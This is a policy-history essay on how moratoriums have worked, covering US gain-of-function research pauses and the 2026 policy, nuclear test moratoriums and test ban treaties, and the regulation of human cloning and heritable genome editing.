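The framework is usually called P3CO, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists the only four projects that the panel reviewed.

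Two of the projects were flu studies that had passed scientific review in 2013. One studied how H7N9, another bird flu virus, might come to spread through the air, and the other studied how bird flu viruses spread among mammals. When the 2014 pause stopped the risky experiments, the researchers used their award money for other work. NIH referred both projects to the panel in 2018, the panel approved them with changes, and funds for the experiments became available in 2019. The halt lasted more than four years for these researchers, including at least a year after NIH had officially lifted it. Support for the mammal project ended in August 2020.

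The panel rejected the other two as proposed. NIH removed the risky part of the one referred in 2019 and funded the rest. It did not fund the one referred in 2024.

These outcomes suggest that the panel did not automatically approve projects, but it is less clear why it received so few. Few researchers may have wanted to do such work, or researchers may have avoided proposing it. Officials may also have interpreted the definition too narrowly and not referred projects that the panel should have reviewed.

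Critics who suspect that officials interpreted the rules narrowly usually point to an NIH grant to the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance for bat coronavirus research involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, some of them argued that the 2014 pause should have stopped this project. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH concluded that the project did not meet the criteria for either the pause or P3CO. Whoever is right about this grant, both sets of rules had a weakness. They applied only if officials expected an experiment to produce a more dangerous virus, and the officials who first judged this worked for the agency that wanted to fund the research.

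### The halt of May 2025

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy to replace P3CO, effective 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

The new halt covered far more research than the one in 2014. The definition quoted in the University of Maine's notice to its researchers covers any infectious agent or toxin if the research makes it more harmful or more transmissible. In June 2025 NIH said it would end support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and would suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in effect. Researchers had until the end of the month, less than two weeks, to say whether their grants complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky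 ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

According to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, officials had 120 days to write the new policy, so it was due on 2 September 2025. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Missing the deadline did not end the suspension, so the research stayed on hold by default while officials worked.

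The new policy keeps the suspension in place until agencies have published guidance and set up a review system, including a single independent body to assess doubtful projects. The policy allows 90 days to create that body, until 18 October 2026. It gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one passage and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. NIH uses the earlier deadline in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and promises to lift the suspension as soon as both steps are complete.

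Researchers were apparently still waiting on 24 November, a week after the earlier deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described the flagged projects as paused and told institutions to watch for guidance. This doesn't prove that NIH missed the deadline, because a university may be slow to update such a list, but the list was current enough to include an NIH notice from 16 November. By then the halt had probably lasted more than eighteen months.

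Some of the research will not restart when the suspension ends. The policy permanently withdraws federal money from experiments that seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Research that merely has the potential for such an outcome can still get funding, but only if the independent body concludes that it is not in the prohibited category.

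This reverses the approach of P3CO, which let the panel approve a dangerous experiment if the benefits justified it. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-time critic of this research, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the policy prohibits experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

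In 2023, Barnett reasonably counted the 2014 pause among the moratoriums that were quickly lifted, although it lasted 38 months. Eight years after the pause seemed to have ended, much of the same work has lost federal funding, with no date for its return. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, so a later administration could relax it without a vote in Congress.

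### Private and foreign laboratories

A funding pause binds only people who take the funder's money. In 2014 the White House could only ask researchers funded from other sources to stop. The 2026 policy has the same limit, and a footnote in it says that stopping all such research by US entities would require further legislation.

The policy does put pressure on universities and companies that receive any federal money for life sciences. They must check all their life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and report privately funded projects of the relevant kinds to their main federal funder every year. The policy "strongly" encourages them to prevent dangerous work but does not order them to. A company that takes no federal money can carry on as before, though this may hurt its chances of getting federal money later.

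Outside the United States, the rules apply only to laboratories with American grants. NIH can cut off their funding, but it can't do this to laboratories with other sponsors. The voluntary pause of 2012 had a wider geographical reach because laboratories outside the United States joined it, including Fouchier's in the Netherlands. However, it covered only one virus, and nobody could punish a laboratory for leaving.

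Verification has also relied mostly on researchers' own reports. The 2026 policy adds random audits of up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern, and an institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Neither measure applies to laboratories outside the system. Such laboratories also had no duty to report their work to US officials during the earlier pauses, so it is hard to tell how much research moved elsewhere.

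### Lost work and the critics' reply

When the 2014 pause ended, Kawaoka told CIDRAP that his group had used a system without live virus to keep looking for mutations that help an enzyme from bird flu viruses work in mammalian cells. He said the group had not been able to test whether those mutations made an actual virus multiply faster. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist then at Boston University, said colleagues' work had been "in limbo" and that they had spent time justifying it. He suggested that nobody knew whether the stalled experiments would have moved the field forward.

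Lipsitch replied that much of the lost knowledge was not worth having. Only a dangerous experiment can show for certain whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread among ferrets, but he argued that the answer for one strain is not very useful because every strain in nature is different. Inglesby added that experts seriously disagreed about whether such projects helped the people who monitor flu in the field. If Lipsitch and Inglesby are right, the 2014 pause did little harm. It held up 11 projects after the exemptions, and at least some of the money went to other research. But their argument depends on a judgment about what scientists would have learned from the experiments that were not done, and Kawaoka's whole program depends on the opposite judgment.

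The complaints about the 2025 halt are harder to dismiss. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that the halt also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd target for a measure against pandemics. The article is a secondhand account of American decisions, but the broad definition makes it believable.

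The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broad categories of research would hinder the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead. Even Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for years, thought the policy was so vague that it could turn out too lax or too strict.

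Wain-Hobson defends the broad definition, arguing that no list can anticipate everything researchers might try, and he welcomes case-by-case review of the gray areas. The 2014 pause partly supports him, since its wording left room for the dispute over the Wuhan grant. But a broad definition is much less disruptive when a review body can already clear harmless projects. In 2025 the government stopped the work first and took more than a year to decide how it could restart.

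## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and the test ban treaties

Laboratories without American grants could ignore the US pauses on virus research. Halts on nuclear testing are harder to enforce, because the parties are rival governments and nobody can cut off their money. Even so, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for almost three years from November 1958. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961, and a burst of more than 200 tests followed. The treaty of 1963 then banned less than the moratorium had, because it allowed tests underground. Barnett's essay describes the halt as a moratorium that later became a treaty, a common description that leaves out the return to testing and the treaty's narrower scope.

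### Eisenhower's one-year offer

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. An American test in 1954 had a yield of 15 megatons (equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT), nearly twice what the testers had expected and about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. A US government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

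President Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether to halt nuclear testing. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons laboratories, wanted more tests to keep the United States ahead. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that refusing to stop would cost the country its allies. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if nobody else tested (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, 2003). This put Eisenhower under pressure to respond.

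Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect secret tests. Scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study four detection methods: sampling the air for radioactive debris, listening for sound waves, recording ground tremors and picking up electromagnetic pulses. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as 1 kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions as small as 5 kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors to a suspicious site.

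The experts finished their report on 21 August 1958. The next day Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The three governments would use the year to negotiate a permanent ban. All three hurried to carry out more tests during September and October.

### How the halt became open-ended

The talks ran to 353 meetings before the Soviet Union walked out in January 1962, according to TIME. The main obstacle was underground testing. A buried explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake, and the instruments of the time could not always distinguish the two. The United States therefore wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders regarded this as a cover for spying. Premier Nikita Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak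 position."

In January 1959, American scientists announced that many more earthquakes resembled nuclear tests than the Geneva experts had thought, which made it harder to agree on a test ban. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly challenged its figures, but the Air Force's work was so secret that a review did not find the error for several years.

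The next problem was decoupling, a theoretical way to hide a nuclear test. A bomb set off in a large underground cavity would cause a far weaker tremor, because the air around it would absorb much of the shock. Eisenhower's science adviser told him in July 1959 that a 100-kiloton explosion might produce the signal of a half-kiloton one. A panel of scientists found the theory sound but doubted that anyone would try it, because hiding even a 10-kiloton test would require a cavity of about a million cubic meters.

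The suspension outlasted its first year, and at the end of December 1959 Eisenhower had to decide whether to extend it into 1960. He announced that the American commitment would expire on 31 December, leaving the country "free" to resume testing, but that it would voluntarily continue to refrain while it tried to negotiate a treaty. The compromise gave something to both the Pentagon and opponents of testing. It also turned a time-limited moratorium into an indefinite one that any of the three governments could leave at any time.

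France, which had never joined the halt, held its first nuclear test in February 1960. The Soviet Union could have used the test as grounds for leaving, since the original Soviet promise depended on nobody else testing. Yet the halt continued for another eighteen months. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests and put a moratorium on the small ones. They still had to agree on the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit where leaders were to settle both points collapsed.

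Nobody built the control posts or carried out an inspection, so each side relied on its own instruments and spies. In April 1961, CIA director Allen Dulles told President Kennedy that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck." A scientific panel that summer could not say whether the Soviet Union was testing in secret. There seems to be no good evidence that it was, but the monitoring was too weak to rule out small underground tests.

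### The tests of 1961 and 1962

By the summer of 1961 the United States was also close to resuming tests. Kennedy's military advisers were pressing him to test, and a Gallup poll in July found that Americans favored testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library. The scientific panel saw no urgent need, but Kennedy told the National Security Council in early August that the country should resume "fairly soon" and that his main difficulty was opinion at the United Nations.

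The Soviet Union solved this difficulty for Kennedy by announcing on 31 August that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb of roughly 100 to 150 kilotons the next day. On 3 September, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests. When Kennedy learned of a third Soviet explosion, he ordered underground tests to begin.

The Soviet Union conducted 31 tests in three months, by the JFK Library's count. On 30 October it exploded the most powerful bomb in history. Burr and Montford give its yield as 50 megatons, and the library gives 58. The United States resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962. That year the four nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, a record, according to Kimball and Boese.

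Before the moratorium, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had averaged about 38 atmospheric tests a year. At that rate, they would have held about 154 between 1959 and 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union held more than 200 in that period, all after August 1961. The comparison is rough because the earlier count leaves out underground tests, which were still rare, and testing might have increased anyway. But the moratorium seems to have postponed tests more than it prevented them, an example of what AI researchers would call overhang.

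The Soviet Union must have begun preparing its test series while the moratorium was in force, because no government could have organized it in the few days between the announcement and the first explosions. It is unclear how long before the announcement the preparations began. They did not breach the moratorium, which covered explosions, not preparations.

The Americans had prepared less. In late July 1961 Kennedy had approved preparations for tests "not earlier than 1962." On 5 September he told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that he wanted the first American test to be larger than the first Soviet one. The commission could not arrange this in time, and the test on 15 September had a yield of only 2.6 kilotons. The United States did not resume atmospheric testing for another seven months, partly because Kennedy was reluctant and kept looking for a diplomatic way out.

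The Soviet Union also had more to gain from testing. That September, a Soviet diplomat told an American colleague that his country had held 70 tests and the United States over 100 (the actual American figure was closer to 200). American officials thought that Soviet designers wanted warheads that used less nuclear material. The confrontation over West Berlin gave Khrushchev another reason to look strong.

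### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Atmospheric tests are hard to hide because winds carry their radioactive debris across borders and their sound waves travel far. American acoustic sensors picked up the Soviet explosion of 1 September 1961 almost at once. Alexander Akalovsky, who took part in the talks, told ADST, an association that records the memories of American diplomats, that above-ground tests did not need inspections "because there would be fallout." The negotiators could therefore do without inspectors if the treaty did not cover underground tests.

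In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two draft treaties, one that would have banned all tests and provided for inspections, and another that would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both.

In 1959 and 1961, the Soviet Union refused offers to ban only atmospheric tests. Those tests were just as easy to detect then as in 1963, so detectability explains the scope of the 1963 treaty better than its timing. By mid-1963, the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The Soviet Union had also quarreled with China, and Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted a treaty to isolate the Chinese, who were about to test their own bomb. Both superpowers had also just finished large series of atmospheric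 tests, which probably made it easier to give up such testing.

Kennedy and Khrushchev tried once more for a complete ban. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted inspections in principle but would allow only two or three a year. The United States asked for eight to ten, and Kennedy had privately authorized his negotiator to settle for five. James Goodby, who worked on the American drafts, thought the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty with only three inspections. The Soviet side also refused to discuss what inspectors would be allowed to do.

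In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and proposed the limited ban instead. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days, using the American draft from 1962 with minor changes. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that only tests "in all environments" could keep the country ahead. Kennedy won their support by promising a vigorous program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

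The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions if no radioactive debris falls outside the country that conducts the test. Article IV gives the treaty unlimited duration, but a member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Each country judges this for itself, so the clause is a weak legal barrier to leaving. Still, the notice period gives other members more warning than the Soviet Union gave in 1961, when it announced one day ahead that it would resume testing.

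The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original members, which removed most of the fallout. France and China refused to sign. France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, the last in 1974, and China conducted 23 between 1964 and 1980. The superpowers meanwhile tested underground for almost three more decades. A second treaty, signed in 1974, limited their underground explosions from 1976 to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

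Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty also weakened the campaign for a complete ban, because it ended the kind of testing that the public could see and feared most. This is plausible, since people had protested mainly about fallout, and a complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate.

### The American moratorium of 1992

The United States held its last nuclear test in September 1992, and Congress then imposed a moratorium that President George H. W. Bush signed into law. The law banned all tests for nine months, until 1 July 1993. It would then have allowed a small number of tests, mainly to check the safety of warheads, until 30 September 1996. It banned any later tests unless another country tested after that date, "at which time the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025).

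President Clinton extended the halt in July 1993 and never conducted the tests that the law allowed. He also ordered the Department of Energy to preserve the country's ability to resume testing. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which ended the legal prohibition under its own terms. Every president since then has kept the moratorium as a matter of policy. It began as a time-limited halt, was due to become a conditional ban, and is now an indefinite moratorium that a president could end without Congress repealing a law.

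The US government made the halt easier to keep by finding another way to check its weapons. In the stockpile stewardship program, scientists run computer simulations and subcritical experiments, which study nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They had done 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, requested $4.2 billion in its 2026 budget for the research program that includes this work.

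The United States also keeps its test site in Nevada and aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order. Safety and environmental rules account for more of that time than engineering does, and a president could waive them by declaring a national emergency. The Arms Control Association, a group that opposes testing, put the minimum at 36 months in *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025).

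### The treaty that never entered into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty has not taken effect because it requires ratification by all of 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

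Requiring all 44 countries to ratify the treaty before it takes effect gives each of them a veto, including those most likely to want to test. The drafters avoided binding some nuclear powers while leaving others free, as the 1963 treaty had left France and China, but the resulting treaty formally binds no country.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Approval required a two-thirds majority. Republican opponents argued that other countries would cheat and that the United States might need tests to modernize its weapons. The current administration has said it will not seek approval, according to Kimball (2025).

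Although the treaty is not yet in force, its monitoring organization already has more than 300 stations that detect tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network can detect an explosion equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT, a tenth the size of the smallest underground test that the Geneva experts hoped to detect reliably. But the organization cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect, so it has no good way to resolve doubts about smaller explosions.

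Governments also disagree about what counts as a test. The United States, Britain and France refrain from any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, even a tiny one. Russia and China say they observe moratoriums but have not defined which activities these rule out, according to the Hoover Institution. Since 2019 the US government has accused Russia of experiments that violate the American standard. If Russia regards very small explosions as permitted, such experiments may not violate its own moratorium.

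### Threats to resume since October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that "because of other countries testing programs" he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis," and that the process would begin immediately. Two days later the United States cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the test moratorium, according to the Arms Control Association. But the energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would conduct any test, said the plans did not involve nuclear explosions. Asked whether people in Nevada should expect a mushroom cloud, he replied, "No, no worries about that," as the Kyiv Post's *‘We Are Only Country Doesn’t Test’* reports.

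Other officials left open the possibility of an explosive test. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. He accused China of conducting one on 22 June 2020. A colleague, Christopher Yeaw, estimated its yield at ten tons of TNT, or more if China had muffled the explosion.

The evidence against China is thin. A station in Kazakhstan recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75, and Yeaw said it was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion. The head of the monitoring organization replied that its stations had detected two very small events that day, both far too weak for it to identify the cause. The Hoover Institution says these statements may be compatible, because the US government may have other information. China calls the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse to resume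 American tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*.

"An equal basis" could therefore allow very different yields. The Hoover Institution suggests that if the United States matched the kind of experiment it attributes to Russia, its tests might yield up to about two kilograms of TNT. If it matched the alleged Chinese test, they might yield ten tons or more, about 5,000 times as much.

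*Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the NNSA planned, in an internal document from February 2026, to carry out the president's directive before the end of 2028. In September the agency set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled nuclear tests, the method of cheating that had worried Eisenhower's advisers in 1959. Its announcement described a decoupled test as the type China had conducted, without mentioning the doubts about that claim (NNSA, 2026).

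American diplomats were also trying to settle the matter directly with China. In September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Kommersant, that they had used confidential talks to propose placing radiation and seismic sensors at test sites. In 2023 the previous head of the NNSA had suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments. Either arrangement would partly replace the inspections that the 1996 treaty cannot yet provide.

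The US government had still not said in October whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Nobody had reported such a test by early December 2026. By then the US moratorium had lasted more than 34 years, about twelve times as long as the one that began in 1958.

### Law, detection and need

Law explains little of this restraint. No treaty bound the three countries that stopped testing in 1958. France and China gave up atmospheric tests without joining the treaty that banned them, and no American statute has prohibited underground tests since 1998. The 1963 treaty is the best evidence that law matters, because its original members stopped testing in the atmosphere and never resumed. But they could still develop almost any weapon they wanted by testing underground, so they gave up little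 by complying.

Detection has had more influence on what governments would agree to than on whether they tested. It determined which tests the 1963 treaty covered, and it now makes a large secret test nearly impossible, but it cannot stop a government that is willing to test openly. American critics of the 1958 moratorium spent years warning about secret Soviet tests, including possible tests behind the moon, but the Soviet Union publicly announced in 1961 that it was resuming testing. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017 despite the monitoring network.

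The United States has probably refrained from testing since 1992 mostly because it has not needed to test. It has conducted 1,030 tests, by the Hoover Institution's count, and has the best simulations. Its weapons laboratories have reported year after year that they see no technical reason for more tests. Even the officials who want to resume testing have argued for equality with Russia and China and have not cited any problem with the warheads.

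This explanation fits China less well. China has held only 45 tests and is expanding its arsenal, so it would probably learn much more from new tests than the United States would. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that an American test would give Russia and China the chance to catch up. The two countries may be refraining from tests partly because they do not want to be blamed for ending the moratorium, and partly because they expect that the United States would then test too.

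A country's need to test also depends on what its rivals do. In 1961 American scientists thought the United States could safely wait, but Kennedy ordered tests within days of the Soviet Union resuming its own, and asked afterward, "What choice did we have?" President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia would respond in kind if others tested. If the other nuclear powers take the same view, one test could end the moratorium for all of them, even if none has a technical reason to test.

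## Human cloning and heritable genome editing

Barnett also gives human cloning and the editing of genes that children inherit as cases where governments turned a moratorium into an indefinite ban. Many countries ban both, but the United States has no permanent federal law against either. It has relied on a president's request, an agency's letter and a clause in a spending bill that expires every year. Even so, there is no good evidence that anyone has cloned a child there or anywhere else, and the only widely accepted report of gene-edited babies comes from China.

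To clone a mammal, scientists replace an egg's nucleus, which holds most of its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from an adult. If the egg begins to divide, it forms an embryo with nearly the same genes as the adult. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer a cloned human embryo to a woman's uterus to produce a child. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo and destroy it.

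Heritable genome editing, or germline editing, changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change on. Most gene therapy is somatic, meaning it alters other cells, such as blood cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the change.

### Clinton's response to Dolly

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The method produced one lamb from 277 cloned embryos, according to *Human Cloning* (Johnson and Williams, 2004).

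On 4 March 1997, President Clinton banned federal funding for the cloning of human beings. His *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997) set no end date. The ban did not cover private laboratories, so in *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997) he asked them to observe a voluntary moratorium until his bioethics commission and "our entire Nation" had had a real chance to debate the ethics. This was close to an indefinite halt, because nobody could say when a nation had finished debating. Three weeks later, the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, endorsed the moratorium in *Support of Voluntary Moratorium* (1997). Its members probably gave up little, since their business was in medicines and farm animals.

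In *Recommendations of the Commission* (June 1997), the members of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission agreed that trying to clone a child would be wrong at that time because it was unsafe. They disagreed about the moral objections, and left it "an open question" whether the country should eventually allow cloning or ban it permanently. They therefore recommended a federal law banning such attempts for three to five years, with a public body reporting on the science and the ethics before the law expired. They expected animal experiments to clarify the risks in the meantime.

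Clinton sent Congress a bill that followed this advice. According to a draft in the files of the Domestic Policy Council, the prohibition would expire after five years, and the commission would report six months before that. But Clinton's case for the bill went further than the commission's. In *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (1997), he argued that cloning could threaten "sacred family bonds", an objection that animal experiments could not resolve.

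Some opponents of cloning thought the expiry date made the bill worthless. "A five year ban is no ban at all," said the campaigners now known as the ETC Group. They predicted the law would lapse at about the time cloning became commercially practical, after public anger had faded. Congress did not pass the bill, so their prediction was never tested. Clinton had said his funding ban would stay until he signed a cloning law, and he never signed one.

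### Why Congress passed no cloning law

Hardly anyone in Congress defended reproductive cloning, but members disagreed about research cloning. Each side refused to pass the other's bill. The Center for Public Integrity counted about 44 cloning bills in the first several years after Dolly. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* sorts most of them into two groups. Republicans generally wanted to outlaw the creation of cloned embryos for any purpose. Democrats generally wanted to outlaw only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a uterus. Critics called this approach "clone-and-kill" because researchers would have to destroy the embryos or freeze them forever.

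The House passed a complete ban on human cloning in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003. The Senate did not vote on either bill. In 2003 the House also rejected, by 231 votes to 174, a substitute that would have banned only reproductive cloning and would have expired after ten years. The expiry date probably did not cause its defeat, since a similar bill without one failed in 2007 by 213 votes to 204.

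The President's Council on Bioethics, which recommended the four-year moratorium on research cloning, had the same trouble. All its members opposed reproductive cloning, but they could not agree on whether the main reason was safety or one of several moral objections. They voted 10 to 7 for the research moratorium. Johnson and Williams report that two of the ten had no ethical problem with the research and switched sides late to allow more time for discussion. Congress did not adopt that moratorium either.

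In the absence of a statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asserted in a 1998 letter that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. Some legal scholars doubted that a cloned embryo counted as a drug, so the FDA might have lost in court. Several states passed their own bans. Louisiana's expired in July 2003, and the state is not on a list of cloning bans that The New Atlantis compiled at least a decade later. There is no sign that anyone took advantage of the lapse. Rhode Island's ban was due to expire in 2010 but is on the list, so the state presumably renewed it.

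Other countries acted faster and more firmly. Germany outlawed cloning in 1990, seven years before the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep. In 1998 the Council of Europe opened a treaty against reproductive cloning, which 14 countries had ratified by mid-2004. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001 while licensing research cloning, and in 2004 Canada made it a crime to create a human clone by any technique. Legislators intended these measures to be permanent from the start, so they are weak evidence that pauses tend to become bans, though Barnett is right that cloning is widely illegal.

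The United Nations tried and failed to write a worldwide treaty on human cloning. France and Germany proposed banning reproductive cloning first and dealing with research cloning later. The United States, Spain and more than 30 other countries insisted on considering both together, and in November 2003 members voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks. The countries that wanted a complete ban would not accept a partial one, whereas the nuclear powers had reached a test ban in 1963 by leaving out the underground tests they could not agree on.

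In March 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a declaration calling on members to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity. The United Nations reported a vote of 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration is not binding, and Britain, China and South Korea said they would continue to allow research cloning. Singapore's delegate complained that there was "still unanimity" about banning reproductive cloning, the one measure a treaty could have contained.

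### The American budget rider

In 2015 Representative Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, proposed adding a rider (a clause on a separate subject) to the bill that funds the FDA. The rider became law on 18 December. *The FDA is prohibited from going germline* explains that the FDA may not spend money reviewing an application for a trial that involves deliberately creating a human embryo with a heritable genetic change, or editing an embryo to add one.

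This is enough to stop any lawful attempt to produce a gene-edited baby in the United States, because researchers need the FDA's permission to test a new drug or biological product on people. The version that the House passed in June 2026 also provides that no such application may take effect, so a company cannot go ahead merely because the FDA has failed to answer (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). Laboratories may still edit embryos with private money if they do not try to start a pregnancy.

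The first rider expired on 30 September 2016, at the end of the budget year, but Congress has kept renewing it. It came closest to lapsing in 2019, when a House subcommittee left it out of a draft. Wagner reports in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA* that the full committee restored it by voice vote on 4 June. Aderholt argued that editing embryos still had "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences", as Scientific American reported.

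The halt legally expires each year unless Congress renews it, but renewal is the political default. Supporters can copy last year's text into a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, while opponents have to remove the clause and explain why they are making gene-edited babies easier to produce. The yearly restriction on funding embryo research continued in the same way.

Congress must vote on the rider every year, but nobody has to report beforehand on whether the risks have changed. Such a report was the most useful part of what the bioethics commission proposed in 1997. Because the FDA may not review applications, it also cannot gain the experience with real proposals that would help Congress decide.

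The rider covers more than its supporters' usual arguments suggest. *Germ line gene editing*, an essay on the history of such federal reactions, points out that the rider also obstructs the FDA's work on techniques for preventing mitochondrial diseases. Mothers pass these diseases on through a small amount of DNA outside the nucleus. The techniques replace the faulty DNA with a donor's and need not edit any gene, but the change is heritable.

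### He Jiankui and the moratorium call of 2019

Scientists had their own informal halt on heritable genome editing, which became an urgent issue with CRISPR-Cas9. This tool uses a guide molecule to lead an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, where the enzyme cuts both strands. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the organizers of a 2015 international summit concluded that nobody should use such tools to make babies until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was a consensus in favor. The organizers did not specify how to tell whether there was a consensus.

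At the next summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed to have edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) gives their names as Lulu and Nana. The twins had already been born, so other scientists could condemn the experiment but not prevent it. CRISPR-Cas9 can cause large unintended changes in an embryo, sometimes including the loss of a whole chromosome. The medical case was also poor, because there are much safer ways to avoid HIV.

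He Jiankui received a three-year prison sentence in 2019 and lost his funding and laboratory. He had expected a far more favorable reaction, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes*. If so, the informal halt failed partly because nobody had made the penalty clear, and his sentence has probably deterred others more than the summit statements did.

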